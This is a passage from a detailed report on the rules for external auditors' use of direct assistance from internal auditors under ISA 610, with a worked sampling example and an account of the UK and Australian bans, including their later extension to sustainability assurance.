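Craig still works for Tarn after both agreements are signed. Tarn promises not to interfere with the work, but it makes no promise about his next pay review, and a manager who resents his findings can hold them against him once the audit is over. The rules also give Marsh no way to penalize the company if it breaks its promise. Her practical remedy is to stop using the internal auditors and have her own staff repeat the work.

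### Direction, supervision and review

Marsh must oversee a task more closely when it involves more judgment, when the risk is higher, or when she has more doubts about the people doing it.

She gives Craig and Dunn written instructions and reminds them to bring her any accounting problem they notice, even one outside the ageing check. She goes through the first ten invoices with them. When they finish, she reads their working papers and considers whether the evidence is sufficient and supports their conclusions.

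As well as reading the working papers, Marsh must check some of the work against the underlying evidence, in this case the original invoices and delivery notes. A sheet with 120 ticks on it looks the same whether or not Craig opened the files. ISA 610 sets no minimum for how much she must check. She decides to recheck 30 of the 120 invoices, chosen at random once the work is complete so that Craig and Dunn cannot know in advance which ones she will examine.

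### What rechecking can catch

Suppose that Craig and Dunn have wrongly passed *k* of the *N* invoices, and that Marsh rechecks *n* of them at random. If she recognises every error she looks at, her chance of finding at least one is:

1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways of choosing *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the chance that all the wrong invoices escape.

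With four wrong invoices, it helps to follow them one at a time. Marsh leaves 90 of the 120 invoices unexamined, so one wrong invoice has a 90/120 chance of escaping. If it escapes, the next has an 89/119 chance, and then 88/118 and 87/117. Her chance of catching at least one is therefore:

1 − (90 × 89 × 88 × 87) / (120 × 119 × 118 × 117) ≈ 0.69, or 69%

With a single wrong invoice, her chance is just 30/120, or 25%. Other cases work out as follows:

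| Invoices rechecked | 1 of 120 wrong | 4 of 120 wrong | 12 of 120 wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 13% | 42% | 81% |
| 30 | 25% | 69% | 97% |
| 60 | 50% | 94% | Over 99% |

Rechecking is much better at detecting widespread bias than one concealed item. If Craig is careless, or gives Tarn the benefit of every doubt, he will probably leave a dozen errors, and Marsh is almost certain to find at least one. If he checks 119 invoices honestly but hides an error in the other because the finance director has pressured him, there is a three-in-four chance that Marsh will miss it. To have a 95% chance of finding that invoice by random rechecking, Marsh would have to look at 114 of the 120. If four invoices were wrong, rechecking 63 would give the same chance of finding at least one.

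The hidden invoice might well be the one that matters. Marsh can improve her odds by choosing some of the invoices herself. If she rechecks the ten largest and a random 20 of the other 110, she will catch any error among the largest. However, her chance of finding one concealed smaller invoice falls from 25% to 18%, and her chance of catching at least one of four smaller ones falls from 69% to 56%. That seems a good trade-off, since a wrong date on a large invoice usually misstates the accounts by more. She could go further and have her own staff check the ten largest from the start.

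If somebody at Tarn has forged a delivery note, Marsh may check it and reach the same wrong answer as Craig. One of her own trainees would probably have been fooled too, so the weakness is in the evidence rather than in the use of direct assistance.

Marsh can't tell from one error whether it was a slip or the result of bias. One error in a random sample of 30 suggests about four in the full 120, but the true number could easily be one or ten. She has to stay alert for signs that her earlier view of Craig and Dunn no longer holds. She could sensibly recheck more of their work to see whether the mistakes all make the debts look newer, since honest mistakes should sometimes make them look older.

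Rechecking also reduces the time that direct assistance saves. At ten minutes an invoice, 30 rechecks take five hours. If instructions and supervision take another three, Marsh's firm saves 12 of the original 20 hours. If she rechecks 63 invoices, the firm saves six and a half hours.

### The audit file

Marsh's file must show how she evaluated the internal auditors' objectivity and competence, and why she gave them the work she did. It must also record who reviewed their work, when, and how extensively. She keeps the two written agreements and the working papers that Craig and Dunn prepared.

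An inspector can use these papers to see that Tarn's employees did the ageing check and to repeat some of it. The requirement appears to cover only internal auditors whom the external auditor used, so Marsh may not have to record why she rejected Bell. She would be wise to record the reason anyway, since an inspector may wonder why the internal auditor with the most experience of receivables did not work on them.

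### Where two careful auditors could differ

Several important words in these rules have no precise definition. Suppose another external auditor, Novak, has the same client and the same facts.

Novak might accept Bell. ISA 610 does not define a "significant" threat or specify how long someone must have been out of a department before testing its work. Novak could restrict Bell to invoices issued after she left credit control, and reason that she knows better than anyone how staff there might disguise an old debt. Marsh's decision is safer, because newer invoices do not change Bell's relationship with her former colleagues. But Novak would have considered the threat and acted to reduce it, and nothing in ISA 610 plainly forbids his choice.

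Novak might also reject Craig, whom Marsh accepted. Craig tested credit limits in June, and internal audit reported the results. Marsh treats the ageing of invoices as a separate subject. Novak could see both as part of whether Tarn manages its customers' debts properly, and conclude that Craig would in effect be reviewing his own work. An even stricter auditor might read the rule as excluding the whole department from anything it has reported on, whoever did the testing. The rule refers to work with which "the internal auditors have been involved", and that phrase could mean only the individuals or their colleagues as well.

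They could also disagree about how much to recheck. If Novak sat beside the internal auditors for most of the work, he might think it enough to recheck ten invoices. That would give him only a 30% chance of catching at least one of four errors, so he would be relying on his supervision for the rest of his assurance. He would still need to determine that the internal auditors had obtained sufficient appropriate evidence.

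"Excessive" is perhaps the hardest term to apply. Suppose Tarn's internal auditors offered 200 hours instead of 20. One external auditor might accept because all the tasks were routine, while another might refuse because outsiders would be uneasy about a company's own staff doing so much of its audit. Investors and lenders will probably never hear about the plan, so each auditor has to guess how they would react.

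This flexibility is useful because a threat that is trivial in a department of 50 may be serious in one of three, and a fixed quota for rechecking would be too low for some tasks and wasteful for others. But the flexibility also makes breaches hard to prove. IESBA tied its definition of the engagement team to compliance with ISA 610, so a firm's independence may depend on whether an inspector shares its view of "significant" or "some". Extreme breaches would still be clear, for example if Marsh had let Bell judge the bad-debt provision.

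### Changes since 2013

The direct assistance rules have hardly changed. The IAASB still lists the standard as ISA 610 (Revised 2013). When it overhauled its quality management standards, it made one small change to the requirement on supervision and review. *Conforming Amendments to ISAs Arising from the QM Projects*, reproduced by the Philippines' Professional Regulation Commission, shows the marked-up text. The external auditor's oversight must now be sufficient "to determine" that the internal auditors have obtained enough appropriate evidence, where the old wording was "to be satisfied". The same substitution appears in several other standards in the document, so the board was probably tidying its language rather than making the direct assistance rules stricter.

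New Zealand's External Reporting Board (XRB) has since reissued its version as *International Standard on Auditing (New Zealand) 610* (2026), for accounting periods that begin on or after 15 December 2026. It includes recent international revisions on going concern, fraud and public interest entities. Its requirements on direct assistance match those of 2013 almost word for word, including the four kinds of forbidden work, the two agreements and the recheck of "some" of the work. The guidance still uses the ageing of receivables as its example.

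ISA 610 is not currently being revised. IAASB's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) lists projects as far ahead as 2029, but none on ISA 610. The October update of IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026) lists none either. Recent amendments on the use of external experts changed four other IAASB standards, but not ISA 610.

The board is consulting until 15 December 2026 on a new version of ISA 330, which could affect a small part of Marsh's work because she would test the credit controllers' monthly check under that standard. According to AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026), a consultation paper for Australian readers, the draft would sometimes let auditors rely on tests of controls alone. They could not do so for a significant risk, or where the risk of error before considering controls is at the higher end, so the change would probably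 not help with Tarn's receivables. The paper's summary of related amendments does not mention ISA 610.

The other project concerns ISA 505, which requires Marsh to keep control of her letters to customers. The IAASB is due to review a draft in December 2026 and, if it approves the draft, to open a public consultation in February 2027.

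## The United Kingdom: the 2013 ban and its extension in 2025

If Tarn Supplies were a British company, Marsh could not use Craig or Dunn, however closely she supervised them. The FRC, the UK's auditing standard-setter, has prohibited direct assistance in audits of financial periods ending from June 2014 onward. It previously allowed the practice with safeguards, and in May 2012 it still planned to keep allowing it. In November 2025 it extended the ban to the checking of companies' sustainability reports.

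### The 2012 proposal to keep direct assistance

The FRC had filled the gap in the old international standard with its own guidance, which allowed direct assistance in certain circumstances. In May 2012 the Auditing Practices Board (APB), the part of the FRC that then wrote auditing standards, proposed adopting the revised international text. According to the FRC's *APB consults on revisions to auditing standards* (2012), external auditors could still obtain direct assistance in "appropriate, limited, circumstances". Nick Land, who chaired the APB, said that using internal audit's work as evidence could make some audits more efficient or effective. He asked auditors, audit committees and users of accounts for their views.

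The APB's draft included the IAASB's rules on direct assistance, shaded grey, although the IAASB had not yet issued them. The APB asked whether the UK should adopt these rules even if the IAASB never issued them. So less than nine months before the ban, the FRC was willing to consider allowing direct assistance without international backing.

The Chartered Institute of Public Finance and Accountancy (CIPFA), the professional body for public service accountants, supported the draft. CIPFA's *Proposed revisions to International Standards on Auditing (UK and Ireland)* (2012) agreed that limited direct assistance was acceptable, and accepted that the UK could publish the shaded rules alone if necessary, ideally in a separate document. ACCA also found the practice acceptable but advised waiting for the final international text, so that UK standards would not change twice in a short time. Most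 other replies must have been similar, because the FRC later acknowledged that its ban went against the view of almost all respondents.

### The reversal in February 2013

The FRC announced in February 2013 that it would adopt the rest of the international revisions but rule out direct assistance. Its board had concluded that using internal audit staff on the engagement team conflicted with the principle of independence. The FRC's Audit and Assurance Council, chaired by Nick Land, had given the same advice. Land had also chaired the APB when it proposed the opposite.

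Land objected to lower independence standards for part of the team because of what shareholders expect of an external auditor. He said that permitting direct assistance "leans against this expectation".

Between May 2012 and February 2013, the FRC apparently came to give more weight to appearances. Internal auditors had not become less independent, and the FRC's announcement did not mention any new evidence about the quality of their work. According to CIPFA's *Further consultation on timing of prohibiting the use of internal auditors* (2013), the FRC wrote in its consultation paper that it had thought further about whether stakeholders saw auditors' independence as compromised, and about the need to be seen to respond.

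Auditors were also under heavy criticism over the banking crisis. In June 2013, in the week that the FRC made the ban final, a parliamentary commission on banking standards concluded that auditors had at worst been "cheerleaders" for banks' questionable reporting, according to Accountancy Age's *FRC draws line between internal and external audit staff*. That criticism was not about direct assistance, and the FRC's announcements did not mention the commission. But the FRC had little to gain in that climate from defending an exception to the independence rules.

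The FRC maintained that the ban did not diverge from ISA 610, which allows national prohibitions. The ban did comply, but the FRC and the IAASB, which issues the standard, disagreed on policy. CIPFA reported that the FRC acknowledged this disagreement.

### The consultation on timing

After deciding to ban direct assistance, the FRC consulted until 12 April on when the ban should start. It also asked how common the practice was in current audits, how a ban would affect costs, and whether audit quality might suffer. The FRC asked these questions only after deciding, which suggests it had no firm figures on how often auditors used direct assistance.

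The FRC's *Feedback Statement and Further consultation* (2017), a web page that archives the exercise, lists 12 responses. Eight came from audit firms, three from professional bodies and one from the National Audit Office, which audits central government. None came from an investor, although the FRC's main argument was about what shareholders expect. The FRC's announcements cite no survey of investors or letter from them, though it may well have heard from them in other ways.

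The FRC first proposed to apply the ban to periods ending on or after 15 March 2014. CIPFA objected that most public bodies had already begun the first financial year the ban would affect, and that some internal auditors might be testing for the external auditor throughout that year. The FRC (2013) accepted this kind of objection and, when it issued the final ban on 19 June 2013, moved the date to periods ending on or after 15 June 2014. A twelve-month period ending that day had begun three days before the announcement, so the ban interrupted almost no audits partway through. Land said the FRC had taken into account that external auditors may plan their use of internal auditors early in the year.

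For a company with a December year end, the first audit under the ban was the 2014 audit. The UK ban took effect six months before the international rules permitting direct assistance.

### What the ban covers

The introduction to the FRC's *ISA (UK and Ireland) 610 (Revised June 2013)* (2013) prohibits direct assistance, including by internal auditors working for any component auditor, in the UK or overseas, whose work the group auditor relies on. If a British group owns a subsidiary in a country that permits direct assistance, the subsidiary's external auditor still cannot use the subsidiary's internal auditors on work for the group audit. Hywel Ball, then head of assurance at Ernst & Young in the UK and Ireland, told Accountancy Age that the ban would complicate the planning of audits with many locations.

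External auditors in the UK may still question internal auditors and use the work that internal auditors do for the company's own purposes. The UK standard suggests that the two groups discuss in advance the timing, sample sizes and selection methods for that work.

This makes the boundary narrow. At the manufacturer with the $10,000 approval rule, for example, the external auditor could mention in January that a test of forty invoices would be useful. If internal audit then puts the test in its own programme, supervises it and reports the result to the board, the external auditor may use it. If the external auditor supervises the same employees doing the same test, that is direct assistance, which the standard forbids. The external auditor therefore has less control during the work under the permitted arrangement.

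### CIPFA's comparison with other evidence

CIPFA's reply in April 2013 went beyond timing and challenged the ban itself. It argued that the risks of direct assistance are not significantly different from those of other evidence that comes from the company or from people working for it, all of which auditors may use:

| Evidence | Who produces it | What the external auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Test under direct assistance | Internal auditors, on the external auditor's instructions | Directs and supervises the work, reviews it, and checks some of it against the original documents |
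| Internal audit's own test | Internal auditors, following their own plan | Evaluates the work and repeats some of it |
| Valuation by an expert whom the company uses | The expert, on the company's instructions | Evaluates the expert and the suitability of the work |
| Routine control, such as approving invoices | The company's staff, as part of their jobs | Tests whether the control worked |

CIPFA added that the external auditor would give internal auditors only a narrow range of less complex tests, and would supervise and review their work. It accepted that this supervision might cost more than supervising the audit firm's own staff, but saw that as another factor in planning an efficient audit.

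CIPFA's argument about the reliability of the evidence is strong. All four kinds come from people with ties to the company, and the external auditor has to decide how far to trust them. Direct assistance may even be the most reliable, because the external auditor chooses the sample, writes the instructions and can watch the work, but isn't there when, for example, a manager approves an invoice.

The comparison is weaker for company experts and routine controls if the concern is appearance. Readers of accounts know that a company prepares its own figures and hires its own valuers, and they rely on the external auditor to check the work as an outsider. An internal auditor giving direct assistance does some of that checking. Tarn's staff produced the ageing report. If Craig and Dunn test it, Tarn's staff also do the first check, and only Marsh's supervision and her recheck of 30 invoices come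 from outside.

Internal audit's own tests are harder for the FRC to distinguish from direct assistance, since they too replace part of the external auditor's testing. The FRC allows external auditors to use these tests, though a shareholder who disliked direct assistance might dislike this just as much. The FRC could answer that independence rules apply to the people who perform the audit, and that internal auditors following their own plan are not performing it. This distinction gives auditors a clear rule and means the FRC doesn't have to explain an exception. It is less clear that the distinction matters to shareholders, who would not ordinarily learn of either arrangement.

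The FRC's claim about what shareholders expect is plausible, but the FRC did not show that direct assistance had damaged anyone's confidence in an audit. Ball said the practice had not worried companies' stakeholders or impaired audit quality, but he gave no evidence either, and his firm stood to lose a source of labour. The ban is easiest to defend as a precaution, since even a small risk to public confidence may be reason enough to stop direct assistance if it saves little.

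### Whether every audit needed the same rule

CIPFA accepted that the FRC should respond to investors, who ultimately pay for the audits of listed companies. But it doubted that people felt the same concern about smaller companies, charities and public bodies, and so questioned whether the ban should cover every audit.

This objection has some force, because Land referred to shareholders in his reasoning in February, and a charity or a local council has none. In June he referred to "stakeholders' expectation" instead. He may have meant to include donors and taxpayers, or he may just have chosen a different word. Donors and taxpayers could care about an auditor's independence as much as shareholders do, but neither CIPFA nor the FRC offered evidence about these groups' views.

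A ban limited to public interest entities would have matched the FRC's February reasoning more closely. Small organisations seldom have internal auditors, so exempting other entities would have mattered mostly to large charities, public bodies and big private companies. A single rule is simpler for auditors, especially in groups that contain both kinds of organisation, but the FRC's announcements did not give simplicity as a reason.

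### How common the practice was and what the ban cost

Ball called restricted direct assistance "a reasonably common feature" of external audits. CIPFA believed it was relatively rare in public sector audits, partly because auditors might avoid it unless the savings substantially outweighed the cost of the extra review. Neither gave a figure, but both could be right, since Ernst & Young's clients include large companies with large internal audit departments.

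CIPFA also expected that the ban would often raise the cost of audits that used direct assistance by a significant percentage. The increase depends on how much direct assistance an audit used. In the Tarn example, direct assistance saves Marsh's firm 12 hours in an audit of 900, so a ban would add about 1.3% to its hours. If Tarn's internal auditors contributed 200 hours instead of 20, and supervision took up the same share of the time, the ban would add about 13%. The cost would therefore fall mainly on audits in which the company's employees did a lot of the work, which are also the ones that would most worry an outsider.

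### The Brydon review

In 2019 Sir Donald Brydon completed an independent review of the quality and effectiveness of audit in the UK. Chartered IIA's *Response to the Proposed International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) (UK) 5000* (2025) quotes a short passage from his report on the UK version of ISA 610. Brydon had frequently heard that the standard was "complex to adhere to", and wrote that external auditors therefore made very limited use of internal audit. He suggested reviewing the standard to encourage greater but still appropriate use. He also wanted external and internal auditors to meet and share all relevant information when the external auditor began planning the audit.

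Brydon blamed complexity for this, and he was describing how auditors use internal audit's work without direct assistance, so the passage does not support blaming the ban. The ban is the simplest rule in the standard, while the complicated rules are about evaluating internal audit's own work and deciding how much of it to use. The IAASB wrote those complicated rules, and they also apply in countries that permit direct assistance.

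The ban's effect is hard to isolate because the revised rules on internal audit's own work took effect in the UK on the same day. A fall in the use of internal audit after June 2014 could have come from either change, and Brydon's passage gives no figures from before or after that date. The IAASB had also heard the same complaint before it revised the standard.

The ban could still have contributed by making external auditors wary of internal auditors in general. When it was announced, Accountancy Age reported that external auditors could no longer seek "help or guidance" from a company's internal audit team. The FRC's ban was narrower than that, but if a trade paper for accountants misread it, some auditors may have too. The Chartered IIA says that the UK standard has inadvertently discouraged an open and cooperative relationship between the two. But its main evidence is Brydon's passage,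 so it does not provide a second source. Better evidence would be a comparison with a country that adopted the same rules on internal audit's own work at about the same time but allowed direct assistance.

The Chartered IIA concedes that Brydon's suggestion may not have been a formal recommendation. In July 2025, more than five years after his report, the institute was still asking the FRC for an urgent review of the standard.

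### ISSA 5000 and the UK version

Many companies now publish information about their effect on the environment and society, such as their greenhouse gas emissions, and some hire an outside firm to check it, a service called sustainability assurance. In November 2024 the IAASB published a standard for this work, the International Standard on Sustainability Assurance (ISSA) 5000. Accountants can use it, as can other specialists who meet its ethical and quality requirements. It covers reasonable assurance, which is comparable to an audit, and limited assurance, for which the provider does less work and gives a weaker conclusion.

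ISSA 5000 permits direct assistance. Suppose a supermarket chain reports the electricity use of its 300 stores, and the assurance provider wants the figures for 40 of them checked against the electricity bills. Under the international standard, the provider could have the chain's internal auditors do this under its supervision.

The FRC (2025) issued a UK version, ISSA (UK) 5000, on 12 November 2025. It applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, although providers may adopt it earlier. The FRC made only one change to the international text, a ban on direct assistance (*Feedback Statement and Impact Assessment*, 2025). Under the ban, the supermarket's assurance provider would have to use its own people to check the 40 stores. If internal audit had already checked the bills for its own purposes, the provider could still evaluate that work and use it.

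The FRC thought the international standard too permissive only on direct assistance. For independence rules in general, it chose to rely on IESBA's code rather than extend its own ethical standard for auditors to sustainability assurance.

### The 2025 consultation

The FRC received 25 responses to its draft. Nine came from firms, seven from professional bodies, three from companies, three from representative groups, two from investors and one from a provider of audit methods. A majority supported the ban, though the FRC did not publish an exact count. Respondents noted in support that the ban would match the 2013 ban for financial audits.

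In 2013 the FRC had overruled almost all its respondents, but in 2025 it gave majority support as a reason to keep the ban. A regulator does not have to follow the majority, and the FRC also argued that, because internal audit is not independent of the company, allowing direct assistance might reduce how much the assurance adds to the market's confidence in the report. Like the 2013 argument, this is a prediction about how outsiders would react. The feedback statement cites no evidence for it, though this time two investors did reply to the consultation.

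The Chartered IIA accepted the principle of the ban but worried that assurance providers who kept their distance from internal auditors might repeat internal audit's work at the company's expense. It proposed adding a sentence telling providers to maintain an open, constructive and cooperative relationship with internal audit, and asked for examples of what was allowed. The risk seems greater in sustainability assurance than in financial audits, because many providers are not auditors. ICAEW's *ISSA (UK) 5000 Consultation* (2025), from the chartered accountants' institute for England and Wales, pointed out that many of them would not know what direct assistance is. ICAEW's members held a range of views, and the institute asked the FRC to reconsider the ban, or to explain it and publish guidance.

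The FRC responded by adding a cross-reference to the paragraph on using internal audit's own work. Providers can see from this that some cooperation is permitted, but it does not help with difficult cases. For example, a provider who suggests that internal audit check 40 particular stores next month may not know whether that counts as direction.

CIPFA opposed the ban more directly in its *ISSA (UK) 5000 consultation* (2025), at least while sustainability assurance was still developing. It argued that the work was new and voluntary, and needed teams with a wider range of skills than financial audits do. It added that internal and external assurance providers could learn from each other, and that a ban might deprive users of fuller assurance. The argument about learning is reasonable, but the one about skills is less persuasive because a company's environmental engineers usually work outside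 internal audit. They could not give direct assistance even without a ban, and the external provider can question them either way.

CIPFA also suggested that assurance reports could disclose any direct use of internal audit. Disclosure would address the FRC's concern about appearance in a way that supervision cannot, because investors would know about the arrangement and could give the report less weight if they disliked it. It would also begin to show whether investors object. However, a brief disclosure would tell them little about how well the provider had supervised the work. The FRC's published response does not discuss the idea.

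The new ban may have little practical effect for now. UK law does not require sustainability assurance, and the FRC notes in its impact assessment that providers can already use the international version of the standard. A provider who wants direct assistance could presumably use that version if the client agreed. The FRC also expected the UK version to add no costs because it adds no requirements, but this expectation would be wrong for a provider that had planned to use internal auditors.

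The UK government's *Developing an oversight regime for assurance of sustainability related financial disclosures* confirms plans for a voluntary oversight regime. If that regime requires its members to use the UK version, they will no longer be able to use direct assistance.

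## Australia: a ban that follows the audit across borders

The AUASB, Australia's auditing standard-setter, voted unanimously on 28 October 2013 to prohibit direct assistance, four months after the FRC finalised its ban. The AUASB's *Auditing Standard ASA 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013) replaces ISA 610's ten paragraphs on the practice with one sentence prohibiting external auditors from using direct assistance. The ban covers audits and reviews, which are less extensive checks, often of half-year accounts. It applies to periods beginning on or after 1 January 2014.

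### The AUASB's reasons

Like the FRC, the AUASB justified its ban by citing internal auditors' lack of independence and what stakeholders expect of external auditors. According to its *Basis for Conclusions ASA 610 Using the Work of Internal Auditors* (2013), a ban would also divide responsibility more clearly between internal and external auditors.

The AUASB also argued that Australian external auditors have legally enforceable duties of independence, scepticism, judgement and competence, which do not bind an internal auditor who helps them. If a member of the audit firm's staff ticks off an invoice without opening the file, the firm's legal duties cover that failure directly, whereas an internal auditor who does the same answers only to an employer and perhaps a professional body.

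The board wrote only that "it could be argued" that the ban would therefore contribute to audit quality. The supervising external auditor still has all these duties, so the difference matters most for the invoices she does not recheck.

The AUASB also thought that direct assistance was uncommon in Australia, though it described its evidence as anecdotal. It cited a 2010 Treasury review to show that people thought well of Australian audits, and saw no reason to start permitting the practice. But a good reputation for audits in general is weak evidence about direct assistance. If few auditors used it, a ban would cause little disruption but also protect few audits.

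The AUASB presented the ban as a clarification. The previous Australian standard, from 2009, stated that it did not deal with direct assistance, and the AUASB took this to mean that auditors could not use it. The old international standard had a similar exclusion, and the IAASB revised it because it left the question unclear. The AUASB's reading is also hard to reconcile with its support in 2010 for the proposed international rules on choosing and supervising internal auditors. It did not mention that support in its reasons for the ban.

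The AUASB also relied on APES 110, the code of ethics that the Accounting Professional and Ethical Standards Board (APESB) writes for Australian accountants, because it considered that the code already ruled out direct assistance. *Prohibiting Sustainability Assurance Practitioners from using Direct Assistance by Internal Auditors* (2024), a later AUASB consultation paper, explains that audit teams in Australia exclude a client's internal auditors because direct assistance is prohibited. IESBA, by contrast, excludes them to make direct assistance possible.

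### Objections on quality and cost

One respondent to the 2013 draft thought that ISA 610's safeguards would protect audit quality, and saw no reason for Australia to differ. Another thought that a ban would not promote quality. The AUASB replied that a ban would promote quality by strengthening independence and the audit's actual and perceived integrity. It cited no comparison of audits with and without direct assistance.

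Two respondents expected higher costs, particularly in groups whose overseas auditors had been using direct assistance. The AUASB accepted that the ban might cause practical and commercial problems, but expected them to affect relatively few audits. It promised to develop guidance with accounting firms and issue it as soon as possible.

### Whether the ban departs from ISA 610

Some respondents argued that Australia could not ban direct assistance and still comply with ISA 610. The AUASB pointed to paragraph 5, in which the IAASB accepts that national law or regulation may prohibit the practice and that auditors subject to such a ban can still comply with the international standards.

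This argument works because ISA 610 makes direct assistance optional. An auditor who never uses it cannot break the conditions for using it, so anyone who obeys the Australian ban also obeys that part of ISA 610. The ban also counts as law, because the AUASB makes its standards as legislative instruments under the Corporations Act 2001. This is slightly circular, since the board that adopts the international standard also makes the law that triggers the exception, but paragraph 5 does not limit who may make such a law or why.

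The respondents had a better argument about the AUASB's own policy of keeping its standards close to those of the IAASB and New Zealand. The policy allowed changes in the public interest where an international standard did not fit principles and practices appropriate to Australia, and the AUASB believed its view of independence met this test. New Zealand's board found no compelling reason to change the same text and let auditors use direct assistance. An auditor of a group with companies in Sydney and Auckland therefore has to deal with two different rules, which the policy is meant to prevent.

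### An Australian parent with an American subsidiary

The ban extends to the audit of a group's overseas components. The AUASB issued guidance on this in May 2015 in a short bulletin, *Internal Audit*. A fictional group illustrates the advice.

Corella is a food company in Melbourne with a subsidiary in Ohio. Lim audits the group, and Ortiz, from an American firm, audits the subsidiary for her. American rules permit direct assistance. Last year, before Australia's ban, the subsidiary's internal auditors observed the year-end stock count for Ortiz at three of its five warehouses.

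Lim has to tell Ortiz about the ban early, in the instructions that a group auditor sends to component auditors. Ortiz can then plan to send her own staff to all five warehouses. Lim may also explain the extra work to Corella's board, since it will probably raise the fee.

If Lim leaves this until February, the 31 December count will already be over. Ortiz could have her staff count the stock in February and work backwards through deliveries and sales to the year end, but that would take longer than observing the original count and would depend on good records. Lim remains responsible for getting enough appropriate evidence. If she cannot, and the stock is material to the group, she may have to modify her opinion to tell readers that she could not verify part of the accounts.

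ASA 610 does not restrict what Ortiz does for other purposes. If American lenders want a separate audit of the subsidiary under American standards, she can use its internal auditors for that audit. But she could not use their work for Lim's audit, and observing the same count twice would make little sense, so the Australian ban would probably change both audits.

If the subsidiary were in Germany, Ortiz's German counterpart would already be banned from using direct assistance. In 2015 the AUASB listed 17 countries, all in Europe, with the same prohibition as Australia. They included eight of the eleven countries whose audit regulators had jointly opposed IESBA's new definition of the engagement team.

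The bulletin appeared 18 months after ASA 610. By then, auditors of companies with a December year end had probably finished their first audits under the ban. For companies with a June year end, which is common in Australia, the first year under the ban was nearly over, so the bulletin's advice to send instructions early came too late to help much. In 2013 the AUASB had promised a formal guidance statement, but the bulletin is not authoritative.

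### A service centre audited abroad

An Australian auditor has less control when the parent company is foreign. Many multinational groups have a shared service centre, one office that handles payments, payroll or computing for all their subsidiaries. Brolga, another fictional company, is a Brisbane pump maker owned by an American group, and the group's centre in Texas pays Brolga's suppliers. The American group auditor tests the centre's payment controls for the whole group. Nair, who audits Brolga's accounts under Australian standards, wants to rely on that test.

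This year the group auditor tests 60 payments and has the group's internal auditors check 45 of them. Nair cannot forbid this, because she is the component auditor and takes her instructions from him. She has to tell him early about the Australian ban and ask how much direct assistance he is using. Otherwise he may send her one conclusion covering all 60 payments.

Once she knows about the 45, she has to decide whether she has enough appropriate evidence. She could count as evidence the 15 payments the group auditor's own staff tested, and check a sample of Brolga's payments against the suppliers' invoices herself. If the centre refuses to give her the documents and she has no other way to test the payments, she may have to modify her opinion.

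The AUASB seems to have softened its position on evidence like the 45 tests. In 2013 it expected firms to identify direct assistance abroad, as far as possible, and avoid relying on the results. In 2015 it told auditors in Nair's situation to judge whether the evidence was sufficient and appropriate. It did not rule out using the 45 tests, so two careful Australian auditors could reach different conclusions from the same file.

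The bulletin also covers separate companies that process payroll or other transactions for many clients. The provider's auditor often writes a report on its controls, which the clients' auditors can use. An Australian auditor has to consider the competence and independence of the provider's auditor, the standards behind the report, and how much the service matters to her client's accounts. She may also need to ask whether the provider's internal auditors gave direct assistance. The AUASB advises her to warn her client during planning that she may need the client's help to contact the provider's auditor.

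She can then rely on the report fully, partly or not at all. If she cannot get enough evidence, she qualifies her opinion when the possible effect on the accounts is material, and declines to give an opinion when it is also pervasive.

The independence problem is somewhat different here, because the provider's internal auditors do not work for the company whose accounts she is auditing. They have little reason to improve that company's profit, but they have a reason to make the provider's controls look good, since the provider could lose clients over a bad report.

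### Breaching the Corporations Act unknowingly

In 2013, one respondent raised cases like Nair's. Section 307A of the Corporations Act requires auditors to follow the auditing standards, which now include the ban. If the group auditor did not mention the internal auditors, Nair might rely on their tests and unknowingly break the law. The respondent thought the auditor of a company using an outside service provider could face the same problem.

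The AUASB answered that it expected firms to have procedures for identifying direct assistance abroad "to the extent possible". This is reasonable advice, but it leaves open whether Nair would breach the Act if she asked the right question and got a false answer. The board suggested that its guidance might address such problems, yet the 2015 bulletin does not mention the Act.

Nair could argue that she has not breached the ban as worded, because she has not directed any internal auditors herself and the group auditor is working under American standards. On that reading, her problem is inadequate evidence rather than a forbidden procedure, which fits the AUASB's approach in 2015. Lim is at greater risk because ASA 610 expressly extends the ban to components of the group she audits.

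### The 2024 consultation on sustainability assurance

Australian law now requires large companies to publish climate reports and have them audited. The largest had to start with financial years beginning on or after 1 January 2025, and two more groups follow from July 2026 and July 2027. In September 2024, before the IAASB published ISSA 5000, the AUASB consulted on banning direct assistance in the Australian version, ASSA 5000. The proposed ban covered internal auditors a company employs and those it hires from an outside provider.

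By then the AUASB's policy was to modify international standards only for "compelling reasons". A change based on Australian ideas of good practice had to promote a significant improvement in quality, and its benefits had to outweigh its costs. The AUASB suggested that a ban would improve quality significantly, but mostly repeated its reasoning from 2013. It asked respondents to estimate any significant costs as a percentage of audit fees.

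The main case against the proposal came from internal auditors' professional body. The *Institute of Internal Auditors – Australia (IIA-AU) Submission* (2024) called the independence argument flawed because the external auditor keeps complete control of the audit regardless of who helps. That does not settle how the arrangement looks to outsiders, and the institute accepted that internal auditors are independent only within their organisation.

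The institute also argued that a ban would contradict section 312 of the Corporations Act, which requires a company's officers to assist its auditor when asked. That argument is weak because the ban limits the kind of help the auditor may use and leaves the duty to assist unchanged.

A more practical objection was that Australia is short of external auditors, and internal auditors know how sustainability data moves through a complicated company. The institute reported that some companies already let internal auditors give direct assistance on sustainability work, although it gave no figures. If so, direct assistance was more common in sustainability work than the AUASB had believed it to be in financial audits.

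But the institute did not want unrestricted direct assistance, because external auditors might take so much of the internal auditors' time that they could not do their own work. It proposed forbidding the practice only where the company's board and internal auditor thought it would harm internal audit. The client could then veto direct assistance to protect its internal audit function, but the proposal would not protect the external auditor's independence.

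### The January 2025 decision

The AUASB decided on the ban on 28 January 2025, at the meeting where it heard from the institute. The *Minutes of the 156th Meeting of the Auditing and Assurance Standards Board* (2025) record that most respondents supported the ban, but give no count. Supporters included the Australasian Council of Auditors-General (2024), which emphasised auditor independence, and the Institute of Public Accountants (2024).

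Two large professional bodies were among the majority that supported extending the ban, although they disliked the ban itself. In a joint letter, CA ANZ and CPA Australia (2024) argued that financial and sustainability reports should have the same rule because different rules could cause confusion. They then asked the AUASB to reconsider both the ban in ASA 610 and the one on sustainability assurance. They also recalled that most respondents in 2013 had considered ISA 610's safeguards sufficient. If so, the AUASB had overruled most of its respondents that year, as the FRC had.

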